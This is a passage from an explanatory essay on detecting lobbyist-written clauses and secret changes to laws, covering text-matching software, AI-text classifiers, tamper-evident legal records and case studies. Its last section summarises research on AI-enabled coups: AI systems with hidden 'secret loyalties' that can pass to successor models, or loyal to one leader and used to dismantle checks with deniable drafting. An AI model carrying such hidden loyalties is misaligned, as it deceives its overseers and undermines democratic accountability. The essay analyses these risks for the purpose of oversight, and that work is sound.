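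Most of the innocuous-looking phrases that came with special-interest money never reached the bill. But McKay found in *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* that amendments backed by a lobbying group were twice as likely as others to get into the law. Contributions were also more closely linked to outcomes at the amendment stage than in votes and floor debates, which more people watch. Monitors therefore have good reason to read amendments.

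Matching language is strong evidence that a group's words reached a senator. The evidence that money caused this is weaker, because lobbyists may hold fundraisers for senators who already agree with them and might have offered the same amendments anyway. McKay tried to rule this out in her journal article *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), which compares the groups' letters with the amendments and finds similar and even identical language. The link with fundraisers persisted after she controlled for ideological agreement, campaign contributions, lobbying expenditure, the group's revenue and its connections to the senator's home state. Donations also reached the senators working on the bill at the most useful moments.

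But statistical controls can account only for factors that somebody has measured. An old friendship between a lobbyist and a senator, for example, could explain both the fundraiser and the amendment. The study also covers only one committee and one unusually valuable bill, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

Another drawback of the study as a model for monitoring is delay, since the journal article came out in 2018, nine years after the senators offered their amendments. In the chapter *Stealth Lobbying, Stealth Contributions, and the Affordable Care Act* (2022), McKay compares these exchanges to needles in a haystack of defensible contacts between legislators and the people they serve.

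Michael Munger, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, calls shared wording an excellent measure of influence. He adds that the copying isn't really plagiarism, since lobbyists are delighted when senators use their text. He also thinks the efforts of rival lobbies mostly cancel out. Even if they do, a small clause that no rival has noticed can still get through.

### How software finds borrowed text

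A legislator who borrows a bill usually changes the name of the state, the dates and a few other details. Software therefore has to look for shared passages within documents that differ. Suppose a lobby group's model bill contains this sentence:

> A city shall not prohibit or limit short-term rentals.

And suppose a legislator's bill contains this one:

> A county shall not prohibit or unreasonably limit short-term rentals.

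A program can split both sentences into overlapping sequences of three words. The lobby group's sentence yields seven ("a city shall", "city shall not" and so on) and the legislator's yields eight. They share three: "shall not prohibit", "not prohibit or" and "limit short-term rentals". That makes 12 different sequences, so the overlap is 3/12, or 25%. Unrelated sentences usually share none, apart from stock legal phrases such as "shall take effect on", which a well-designed program ignores.

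This is fast, because the program can store every sequence in an index and look up new ones. But changing a single word can stop three sequences from matching. A slower method, local alignment, tolerates small edits better. It lines up the two sentences word by word and, for example, adds two points for each match and subtracts one for each mismatch or extra word. The eight matching words here add up to 16 points. The alignment loses one point for "city" against "county" and another for the extra word "unreasonably", which leaves 14. An exact copy would have scored 18.

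The alignment is "local" because the program searches for the best-matching stretch and ignores everything around it. Whenever the running score would fall below zero, the program resets it to zero. A borrowed paragraph can therefore stand out even in a thousand-page bill. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which came from biology. It takes a lot of computation, since aligning two 10,000-word bills means filling in a table with 100 million cells.

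A high score doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both documents drew on an older law. Dates help, but a provision's history can be surprising even when nobody has hidden it. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp used text reuse to trace ideas through Congress. They point out that the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance, a central part of a Democratic law, first emerged in Congress in Republican bills of 1993.

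### Copied bills in American states

Fellows at the University of Chicago built an early tool of this kind, Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, in 2015. A user pastes in a document, and the tool returns the best matches with the shared text highlighted. The team had more than 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation from five major lobbying groups, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *DSSGʼs Data Fest 2015*. InformationWeek's *Data for Good* explains that, to save computing time, a search engine first picks out 100 likely matches and the program aligns the document with only those.

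The results can show a bill's whole history. Data Science for Social Good traced one that failed in South Carolina in 2010, appeared in 14 states in 2011 and then spread to others. By the end of 2014, legislatures had passed it eight times, including twice in Kansas.

One of the fellows was surprised by how much model legislation the groups had put on their own websites. This made the work easier, but it also meant the detector was best at finding text whose authors weren't hiding it. The detector can't match a paragraph that a lobbyist sends to one friendly staffer and never publishes.

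The largest search of this kind was "Copy, Paste, Legislate", which USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published in 2019. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states, using the equivalent of 150 computers for months. They found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model bills over the previous eight years, and more than 2,100 of those became law. Finding matches takes much less work than finding out what they mean. In a separate analysis, the Center found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases but traced the origins of that language in only dozens of them.

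Some of what the reporters found was manipulation as defined here. The Asbestos Transparency Act, a model bill from the industry-supported American Legislative Exchange Council, appeared in at least 32 states and became law in 12. Despite its title, it made people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. Seeking that money can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. The bill's sponsor in Colorado relied on an expert witness without knowing that the witness worked for the US Chamber of Commerce.

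Legislators often didn't know what they were sponsoring either. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew the text came from model legislation, but 20 said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 such bills, mostly based on short memos that didn't say who wrote the bills.

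Other matches were harmless, such as model bills that made it easier for members of the military to vote. A match is a reason to ask a legislator where the text came from, and the answer may be a good one.

This kind of monitoring also needs people to maintain it. Rui Kaneya and colleagues at the Center for Public Integrity built a public tracker that let anyone check a passage against bills in other states, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. The Center closed in 2025 and dissolved in July 2026. According to a notice above the Center's *You elected them to write new laws*, another organisation preserves the site as an archive, but the Center has no staff left to look into new bills.

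### Language models as readers

Language models can compare documents that share few words. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used GPT-4 to read the quarterly reports that US lobbyists must file and judge whether each client supported a bill, opposed it, wanted to amend it or was only monitoring it. Many reports are too vague to show a position, so the researchers trained a second model on the network of groups, lobbyists, bills and legislators to infer a group's position from what similar groups do.

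The dataset covers 12,032 groups, 42,475 bills and 279,104 positions between 2009 and 2022. GPT-4 agreed with human readers in 97% of 391 test cases, but two people had already agreed on those cases, so they were probably easier than average. The network model was right about 79% of the time and did worst at recognising opposition. The researchers kept only its more confident guesses, but these still make up 70% of the dataset. A reporter could use the dataset to list companies to call about a bill, but would be unwise to print that a company opposed the bill based only on the model's guess. Sponsors who never file a report are not in the data.

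*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* compares the meaning of lobbies' position papers with that of members' speeches. No list of true links between lobbies and members exists, so the researchers checked their results against retweets and publicly disclosed meetings. Given one real link and one false one, their best method would rank the real one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

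Other researchers study what happens to a text inside parliament. Rodilla Lázaro and Casas, in *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, work with about 93,000 amendments from the Spanish parliament. They note that word matching fails on amendments that only delete something, because such an amendment may name the article to remove without quoting it. This is a serious gap, since the 2006 clause on US attorneys did its damage by removing a time limit. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) uses a language model to check Greek ministers' promises against the laws they passed. The researchers picked three promises per law by hand and warn that the model may report vague wording where a lawyer would see standard drafting. Monitoring laws as they go through parliament is still a longer-term goal for them.

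Together, these methods could in principle trace a request from a lobbyist's paper to an amendment and then to a law, but each project so far covers only part of that route.

### A working monitor in California

The news organisation CalMatters (2024) launched the monitor Digital Democracy in April 2024. It collects every word spoken in the California legislature's public hearings, every bill, every vote and every dollar given to the state's 120 legislators. It also records each bill's supporters, opponents and lobbyists, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry.

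The public can search the database. Reporters also get "tip sheets", in which an AI system flags anomalies such as unusual votes or possible conflicts of interest. CalMatters doesn't publish the tip sheets. In JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, a CalMatters representative compares them to the notes in a reporter's notebook, which nobody should mistake for facts. Other newsrooms in the state can get them for free.

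Its best-known finding, drawn from more than a million votes over five years, was that Democrats, who control the legislature, voted "no" less than 1% of the time, CalMatters reported. Legislators who want to stop a bill often abstain, so it fails without anyone opposing it on the record. CBS News' *Digital Democracy* followed parents whose bills to toughen laws on fentanyl dealers died in committee without a single "no" vote. The National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* describes a bill on wildfire liability that died in a committee whose members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed it.

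No text-matching program would have found any of this, because an abstention adds no words to a law. Quietly killing bills is also one way to cause deliberate drift. But as in McKay's study, the cause is in doubt, because unions may give money to legislators who already agree with them. A low rate of "no" votes can also be innocent if party leaders bring forward only bills they expect to pass. And a list of good stories doesn't show how many tips led nowhere.

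The system still depends on reporters having time to follow up. *Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* includes a survey of 193 journalists. Nearly all thought covering legislatures was important, but only 37% felt they had the resources to do it.

### When AI rewords the passage

Much of the evidence above comes from people who copied text because they had little reason not to. A chatbot can now reword a passage in seconds, and might eventually find and write the useful clauses as well. Suppose the legislator's bill had contained this sentence instead:

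> Local governments have no power to ban or restrict holiday lets.

The reworded sentence would have much the same effect as the lobby group's, but the only word they share is "or", so they have no three-word sequence in common and the alignment score falls from 14 to 2. The 2019 investigation already missed bills that adapted an idea in new language, and easy rewording will make this worse.

But rewording a law can change its effect. "Holiday lets" might not cover a flat that a nurse rents for a three-month contract, and a court could read "restrict" more narrowly than "limit". A lobbyist who needs a precise effect has to keep the defined terms, thresholds and cross-references, or pay a lawyer to check the new version. Rewording is safest when the exact effect doesn't matter much, but then the clause is also worth less to the lobbyist.

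People are careless too. *Ethanol lobbyist helped MEP write question to European Commission on fuels* (Eccles and Griera, 2025) reported that a lobbyist had partly drafted a question from a member of the European Parliament. This came out because nobody had removed the tracked changes from the document. It's hard to build a monitoring system on mistakes like this, but they will probably continue.

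AI may also create misleading matches. Two staffers who ask the same chatbot for the same kind of clause could get similar wording without any contact with each other. An investigator used to treating shared phrases as a sign of a common author would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Measuring AI's share and attributing one text

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of texts AI has written, even when they can't be sure about any single document. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) does this for written statements in the UK Parliament and members' motions in the Swedish Parliament. Neither kind of text is a law, though a Swedish motion may propose one.

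For each language, they took 1,400 texts from before modern chatbots, had a language model summarise each one, and had a model write a new text from the summary. They then trained a classifier to tell the human texts from the AI ones. It gives every word and pair of neighbouring words a positive or negative weight and labels a text as AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more, so anyone can see which words counted. On paragraphs not used in training, it was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish.

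The researchers applied it to newer texts in two ways, first to each text as a whole and then to separate paragraphs:

| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2026 (to late April) | 2.1% | 15.5% |

None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports no significant differences between political parties.

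The early rows provide a baseline, because members almost certainly didn't use chatbots then, so the flags must be errors. If *r* is the share of texts flagged, *f* the share of human texts flagged by mistake and *s* the share of AI-assisted texts that the classifier catches, then

true share = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the UK in 2026, *r* is 15.5% and *f* is 2.4%. The true share is about 15% if the classifier catches 90% of AI-assisted texts, and over 27% if it catches only half. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on passages that AI had written in full, so we don't know how well it catches text that a person and a chatbot wrote together. The error rate could also have changed since 2021 if people have started to write more like chatbots. Still, the rise is large enough that some of it is very likely real.

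This correction works for a collection because the errors average out, but it can't identify which flagged texts are errors. In 2022, for example, the classifier flagged a paragraph in 3.5% of UK texts, not far above the 2.4% it flagged by mistake the year before, so a member accused on that evidence would probably have been innocent.

Short texts are even harder to classify. The researchers ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 words because the classifier relies on many small clues, and a piece of microlegislation can easily be shorter than that. Suvanto and colleagues cite several studies in which people did little better than chance, so human readers are no substitute for the classifier.

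For detecting manipulation, knowing who asked for a clause is much more useful than knowing that AI wrote it. A lobbyist might decide exactly what a clause should do and let a chatbot choose the words. A member's own staffer might do the same, and the two clauses could look alike. Correctly flagging both as AI-written would not identify who gave the instructions, and no method can reliably separate the person's contribution to such a text from the machine's.

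### Comparing what clauses do

Supporters of text monitoring can deal with rewording by comparing the effects of clauses instead of their words. A program would record whom each clause binds, what it requires or forbids, any threshold or exception, and who gains or loses. The lobby group's sentence on short-term rentals and its reworded version would then get nearly the same entry, since both stop local governments from restricting rentals and benefit owners and booking websites.

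This would also correct a weakness in word matching. In the example above, adding "unreasonably" lowered the score by one point out of 18, the same as changing "city" to "county". But "unreasonably" may be the most important word in the sentence legally, because it lets a county impose reasonable limits. A record of effects would list it as an exception.

Asking who benefits can lead to a sponsor even when the title is misleading. Five insurers held more than half of the country's exposure to asbestos claims, so anyone who worked out what the Asbestos Transparency Act did would have had a short list of companies to investigate. But benefiting from a rule is weak evidence of having written it, as the case of Estonia's online casinos showed.

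Comparing effects will therefore find more connections, but each will be weaker evidence of a common source. Two documents that share 40 unusual words almost certainly have a common source, whereas two groups can easily want the same policy without having spoken. Language models will also misread some clauses, as the Greek project's team expects its own to. A match in meaning is more convincing when supported by other evidence, such as a meeting or a fundraiser shortly before the amendment.

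It also requires a record of what people asked for. McKay could compare 866 groups' requests with amendments because the groups had put them in writing. If a lobbyist makes a request by phone, there is nothing to compare the clause with.

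## The case for records that show every change and who made it

Comparing texts works only if the earlier versions still exist and nobody has altered them. Some lawyers and computer scientists therefore want governments to keep a permanent record of every version of a rule, with its date and the officials who approved it. An investigator could then start with a full list of changes and the people responsible for each, instead of trying to reconstruct one years later.

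A record of changes to a rule has to be tamper-evident, meaning that people who check it can see whether someone has altered it since it was made. It doesn't have to stop anyone from changing the rule. If the negotiators of the 2006 clause on US attorneys had kept such a record, nobody would have needed to ask ten months later who had inserted the clause.

### A chain of fingerprints

A tamper-evident record relies on fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and a changed text almost always gives a different one. Each new entry in the record includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain.

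In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, a city sets how many days a building permit lasts and later changes the number twice. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number of days and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Rule | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A permit lasts 120 days | None (0) | 0 × 7 + 120 = 120 | 20 |
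| 2 | A permit lasts 150 days | 20 | 20 × 7 + 150 = 290 | 90 |
| 3 | A permit lasts 100 days | 90 | 90 × 7 + 100 = 730 | 30 |

Years later, an official secretly edits entry 1 to say 125 days. Its fingerprint is now 25, but entry 2 still contains the old one, 20, so anyone who checks will notice. The official could make the chain consistent again by recalculating everything that follows, which gives entry 2 a fingerprint of 25 and entry 3 a fingerprint of 75. But if a library wrote down the old final fingerprint, 30, it can tell that somebody has changed something. That one number is enough to detect a change anywhere in the history, as long as someone outside the city's control holds it.

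The toy fingerprint is easy to cheat. Changing 120 days to 220 leaves the last two digits the same, so the fingerprint wouldn't reveal that edit. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share one.

Officials also sign each entry to show who made the change. They sign with a secret key, which they can keep on a small hardware device. Only someone with the key can produce the signature, which anyone can check. A government can require several signatures so that a bribed or careless employee can't add an entry alone.

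### Securing published law

More than 20 US states have already accepted a duty to keep trustworthy electronic records of their law by adopting the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, issued the act in 2011. According to the Center for Technology in Government's summary, the act requires a state to give people a way to check that official electronic texts are unaltered, to preserve the texts, and to keep them permanently open to the public.

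The act takes what the Yale Journal on Regulation calls an "outcomes-based approach", letting states choose their own methods. A state could, for example, sign each document separately. Readers could then tell that a document was genuine, but they might not notice if an earlier version had disappeared.

The Archive Framework, or TAF, is designed to reveal missing versions as well. Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues built it with Open Law Library, which helps governments publish their laws online, and describe it in *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF* (2026). The system grew out of work with Washington, D.C. that began in 2017. Fourteen US jurisdictions now use it, including the cities of Baltimore and San Mateo and several tribal governments, and Maryland is introducing it statewide.

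TAF stores the laws in Git, a program that keeps every version of a set of files. Someone who controls the server can rewrite Git's history, so TAF keeps a separate, signed list of the genuine versions. To publish an update, staff plug in their hardware keys and sign. When a library or a citizen downloads the update, the software checks each new version against the list in order and stops at the first mismatch. The list can also include legal dates, so a lawyer can retrieve the law as it stood on a particular day.

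Vaderna and colleagues tested how TAF responds to various attacks on the record:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes the laws but not the signed list | The software rejects the change |
| An intruder also edits the list but lacks the keys | The software rejects the change |
| An intruder deletes recent versions from the laws and the list together | New users notice nothing, but anyone with an older copy gets an error |
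| Someone with enough keys signs a false version | The software accepts it without an alarm |

TAF protects well against outsiders and lone insiders, but much less well against a government that wants to falsify its own law, because the government's staff hold the keys. Even so, the false version would appear in the chain as a new, signed change that anyone could read. To remove an old version without being noticed, the government would also have to change every copy held elsewhere. Vaderna and colleagues warn that a government could pressure all domestic publishers and hosts into rewriting history, leaving the authentic record only in a foreign library. The software would show that the copies differ, but people would have to decide which one to believe.

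The system also changed how honest officials work. Many were used to correcting mistakes silently, but in TAF a correction appears as a new entry and the mistake stays visible. While preparing to adopt it, several publishers reviewed decades of material and found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering dating back to the 1970s. Nobody suggests that these errors were deliberate, but if a paragraph can be missing from the official text for about 50 years, a deliberate deletion could also go unnoticed for a long time. The publishers had to find these errors by reviewing the texts, because a chain that starts in 2019 can't reveal earlier deletions.

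Checking the record takes little time or computing power. On an ordinary desktop computer, the software verified all 3,346 signed versions in San Mateo's record in about 21 seconds.

### Two words missing from a Polish bill

TAF protects published laws, but someone who wants to change a rule secretly may find it easier to alter the draft. In Poland, two words disappeared from a broadcasting bill that, among other things, limited who could own a national television station. The prime minister sent the bill to parliament on 27 March 2002, according to *Discussion on the Draft Broadcasting Act* (Pęk, 2002).

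The ban was meant to cover "owners of newspapers or periodicals". Somebody deleted "or periodicals", which would have exempted a company that published magazines but no newspaper. According to a correction on the Open Society Foundations' *Errata Page* (2005), parliamentary hearings later found that unauthorised officials had worked on the amendments and that the words were removed "for unstated reasons".

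The hearings followed a bribery scandal. In July 2002 the film producer Lew Rywin visited Adam Michnik, editor of the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza*, and asked for $17.5 million. He said that in return the bill would lose the passages that stopped the paper's publisher, Agora, from buying a television channel. Michnik recorded the conversation, and his paper published the story that December. *Parliamentary Commission Investigating Allegations* (Strothmann, 2003) reports that parliament set up a commission on 10 January 2003 to investigate possible irregularities in the revision of the law. According to Polskie Radio, Rywin claimed to speak for a "group holding the power" but never identified its members, even after a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

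A signed record of the drafts would have shown which version first omitted the two words and whose key was used to approve it. An unauthorised official, having no key, would have had to borrow one or persuade a colleague to sign. The record would not have shown whether the deletion was a typist's mistake or somebody had paid for it, but the commission would have known from the start whom to ask.

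Governments have reasons to keep drafts confidential, and TAF treats the leak of an unpublished draft as a threat. A ministry could keep its drafts private by publishing only the fingerprint of each one on the day it was written. It would add random characters to the text before computing the fingerprint, so that outsiders couldn't test guesses about the wording. If an inquiry later demanded the drafts, it could check them against the fingerprints to confirm that the ministry had handed over the originals. This wouldn't help if officials did their real drafting elsewhere and recorded only the final version.

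### A US law that the two chambers never jointly passed

The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 was supposed to cut US federal spending by about $39 billion over five years. One provision concerned Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and set how long it would pay rent on equipment such as wheelchairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutionality of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* (2007) and the court record give the sequence of events:

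| Step | Rental period in the text |
|---|---|
| The Senate passes the bill on 21 December 2005, by 51 votes to 50 | 13 months |
| A Senate clerk prepares the copy for the House | 36 months, by mistake |
| The House passes that copy on 1 February 2006, by 216 votes to 214 | 36 months |
| A Senate clerk prepares the final copy | 13 months |
| President Bush signs the final copy on 8 February 2006 | 13 months |

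The US Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text. Here the House never passed the text that the president signed.

The clerk's mistake looks innocent, because a neighbouring passage of the bill gave 36 months for oxygen equipment. But in a letter from the House Committee on Government Reform (2006), its senior Democrat, Henry Waxman, wrote that House Republican leaders had learned of the error in January and held the vote without telling the Democrats. The normal remedy was to return the bill to the Senate for correction. Waxman suggested that the leaders feared another Senate vote, since the vice president had already had to break a tie there.

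If Waxman was right, this was manipulation as defined here, because the leaders hid how the law was passed. But he was their political opponent, and the Congressional Research Service's account doesn't mention what the leaders knew.

A fingerprint check would have caught the error before the House voted, because the text the Senate passed and the copy the House received would have had different fingerprints. Every member could have seen the difference, so the leaders couldn't have kept the error to themselves, though they could still have gone ahead with the vote.

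### Why the courts refused to look

Several people and organisations sued to have the act declared invalid. One was Public Citizen, a consumer group that often goes to court and objected to the act raising the fee for filing a federal lawsuit from $250 to $350. The courts rejected these challenges under the enrolled-bill rule.

An enrolled bill is the final copy of a bill that has passed both chambers of Congress. The presiding officers of the House and Senate sign it before it goes to the president. Under the enrolled bill rule, courts accept those signatures as conclusive proof that Congress passed the text and don't consider other evidence.

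The Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892). Importers who objected to new duties cited Congress's own records to argue that the enrolled copy of the tariff bill was missing a part that Congress had passed. The Court refused to consider those records. It thought that judges owed respect to the other branches, and that it would be dangerous to let the validity of laws depend on journals kept by junior officials.

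In *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia*, Edwards (2007) wrote for a federal appeals court that the 1892 decision settled the matter, so the court didn't need to decide whether the House had passed a different text. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2007.

A good argument for the rule is that without it, anyone who disliked a law could search its history for clerical errors, and people would be less sure which laws were valid. The 1892 Court's distrust of the journals is a weaker reason today, because a tamper-evident record could be much more reliable than a nineteenth-century clerk's journal. But in a second case about the act, another appeals court held that it couldn't create exceptions to the rule because of new technology unless the Supreme Court did so first. Better records also wouldn't weaken the argument that courts should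 respect Congress.

A record can therefore prove that Congress broke the rules for making laws without giving anyone a way to overturn the result in court. In this case, the error was found quickly. Waxman's letter cites an article about it from 9 February, the day after the president signed. Congress didn't provide a remedy either. On the evening of the signing, the Senate agreed to a resolution declaring the signed text to be the true one, but the House never took it up. A week later, the House voted 219 to 187 to set aside a Democratic proposal for an investigation.

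### The missing sections of the online Constitution

In August 2025, visitors to Constitution Annotated, a Library of Congress website, found that part of the US Constitution was missing. The site shows the text with notes on how courts have interpreted it. The end of Article I, Section 8 and all of Sections 9 and 10 had disappeared. According to Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025), the missing provisions included habeas corpus, which protects people from unlawful detention, and the clause on gifts to officials from foreign governments.

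*Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website* (Putterman, 2025) explained that the omission did not change the law. But the site had almost 15 million visitors that year, and a suspicious reader could easily have seen a motive, because the missing passages limit what the government may do.

The Library's inspector general investigated, and Benoit (2026), in *Management Advisory Memorandum*, traced the problem to a routine update on 4 August, when staff added notes on recent Supreme Court decisions. One link lacked a required label, so the software stopped processing Article I at that point and everything after it vanished from the page. Members of the public reported this on 5 August, and technicians corrected the file that afternoon. The next day somebody twice replaced the corrected file with the old one by accident. Staff fixed the site for good by 4:45 pm. Benoit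 found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence.

The Library could reconstruct these events to the minute because it kept the files in Git and had records of the transfers and staff messages. From outside the Library, Lead Stories (2025) could establish only that the text had disappeared between 17 July and 6 August, by comparing copies of the page saved by the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. If the Library had published its version history, anyone could have seen on the first day that the text disappeared at the same time as an update to the notes. That would have been weak evidence of innocence, because someone deleting the text on purpose might also have used a routine update as cover. Benoit also relied on interviews, a demonstration of the publishing process and the fact that the text broke off exactly where the faulty label was.

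The fault appeared when the software turned a file into a web page, so a chain containing only the source files might have missed it. The record also needs a fingerprint of the page that people read. The Constitution is easier to monitor this way than most governing rules because its wording should change only when the country ratifies an amendment, which last happened in 1992. Any other change to the wording on the page should trigger an immediate alarm.

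### Records full of false comments

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite public comment before adopting it. The comments become part of the official record, which can be wrong about who sent them even if it preserves every comment exactly as it arrived.

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. In 2021, after a long investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake. About 8.5 million came from a campaign supporting the repeal, funded by broadband companies, whose contractors used real people's names, mostly without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented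 names.

A chain of fingerprints would have preserved all 18 million fake comments exactly as submitted, but it would not have shown who was behind them. To establish that, investigators had to obtain emails, invoices and data from the companies involved. Their findings came four years after the comments and more than three years after the commission voted for repeal.

Language models make such campaigns harder to recognise from the text, because they can write a different letter for every name. An agency can still ask the people named whether they sent the comments. If 30% of the comments are fake, a random sample of 20 has less than a 0.1% chance (0.7^20) of containing no fakes. In practice the agency would need a larger sample, since some people won't reply and others will have forgotten what they signed. Invented people can't reply, so many dead addresses would also be a warning sign.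 This check costs little, and the agency could do it before adopting the rule.

These records would not identify every misleading campaign. Someone may sincerely agree with a comment that a company's chatbot wrote for them. The comment is then genuine, and the company is manipulating the process only if it hides its role.

### Recording the use of AI

When officials use AI to write or apply rules, a record of the text alone leaves out the system that helped produce it. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes new duties for agencies that use AI in their decisions.

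An agency would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system involved, describing the system's purpose, the version used, and how the agency had tested and monitored it. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the evidence and reasoning that courts examine when somebody challenges an agency's decision.

Caputo also wants some software updates to count as changes to a rule. An agency might, for example, use a model to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. If the old version approves 620 of 1,000 test applications and the new version approves 540 of them, 80 fewer of these applicants would receive the benefit, even though the regulation's wording has not changed. Under Caputo's "material-model-change trigger", an update that amounts to amending the rule would require the same kind of public process as an amendment.

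This would address a kind of conversion that text comparison can't detect. The agency would have to run both versions on the same cases, because the applicants may change from year to year. It would also need a threshold for what counts as material. If the threshold were a fall of five percentage points, the agency could make three updates that each caused a four-point fall and never reach it. It would therefore have to compare each version with the last one that went through a public process, as well as with the version just before it.

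Under the third part of the proposal, courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI systems to a set standard. This gives agencies a reason to keep good records, but a weak audit could protect a skewed system from the courts.

The main objection is that government already has too many procedures. Caputo acknowledges this and cites a recent US air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. A record that large can make a decision harder to understand, and it may be easier to hide a clause there than in a short one. Caputo still expects dossiers to reduce the burden overall, because an agency can reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, and courts and the public could use AI to search the results. That seems plausible for a model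 that handles thousands of similar claims, but less so for one that helps draft a single unusual regulation.

Dossiers would also cover only the systems that agencies admit to using. An official who pastes a draft into a chatbot on a personal phone creates no entry. California's proposed ban on laws written by AI has the same problem. A log can help honest officials show how they worked, but a missing entry doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. A log of prompts also wouldn't identify a lobbyist who had told the official what to ask for. Identifying the lobbyist is a matter for lobbying disclosure.

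The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act don't clearly apply to AI used to draft legislation. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to keep logs, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping judges interpret the law and influencing how people vote, but not drafting legislation. An AI tool that helps judges research the law may therefore face stricter rules than one that helps write it.

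### Rules that nobody has published

Records can't reveal changes to a rule if the public has never seen its text. The US government's arrangements for testing new AI models are a current example. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

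*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the administration's AI testing framework amounts to a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

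If officials tighten or relax the conditions for one company, outsiders have no earlier version to compare them with. They can only watch what happens to each model and guess at the rule, much as V-Dem's experts judge a legislature by its conduct. With so few model releases, they would struggle to tell a consistent standard from favouritism.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the details of a security test could help people defeat it. That is a weaker reason to hide who makes the decision, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal. The government could publish that information and release only a cryptographic fingerprint of the confidential tests, which would let a later inquiry check whether officials had changed the tests.

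US law already discourages secret rules to some extent. Under the Freedom of Information Act, if an agency was required to publish a rule and did not, it generally can't enforce the rule against someone unless that person had actual and timely notice of its terms. So if an official tells a company privately what it must do, the agency may be able to hold the company to it while everyone else remains unaware that the rule exists.

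## The case for watching AI systems and the people who command them

A signed record shows which official approved a clause, but not how the official came to want it. If an AI system proposed the wording, the official may have approved it without knowing that somebody had trained the system to propose it. Some researchers would therefore start monitoring earlier, with the AI systems and the people who control them.

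*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives reasons to watch both AI systems and the people who command them. It mostly concerns sudden seizures of power but also covers democratic backsliding. A leader with sole command of a large, skilled AI workforce could exploit legal loopholes and "strategically dismantle checks and balances while maintaining plausible deniability".

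Deniability would be easy if AI also advised officials and drafted the rules, because each change would come with a competent legal justification. If anyone noticed that a definition favoured the government, the government could call it a drafting error, and people might believe it because chatbots do make such errors. Skewing a definition in a bill takes much less skill than Forethought had in mind. It was considering systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy and persuasion, which it described as far beyond the AI of April 2025.

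### How control of AI could become control of rules

Even a dictator depends on other people, who might refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken this check.

AI systems have a *singular loyalty* if they openly obey one leader, even when doing so conflicts with the law or the institution's purpose. In Forethought's example, which resembles Rozenshtein's, a president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first. This would be especially dangerous in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

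An AI system's *secret loyalty* is hidden from its users. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading AI company, though an official or a foreign state could also plant such a loyalty. It could spread to later systems, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A ministry might test its drafting tool carefully and still miss a loyalty that entered the product line two generations earlier.

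*Exclusive access* means a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. The AI itself may have no hidden aims, in which case auditing it would reveal nothing wrong.

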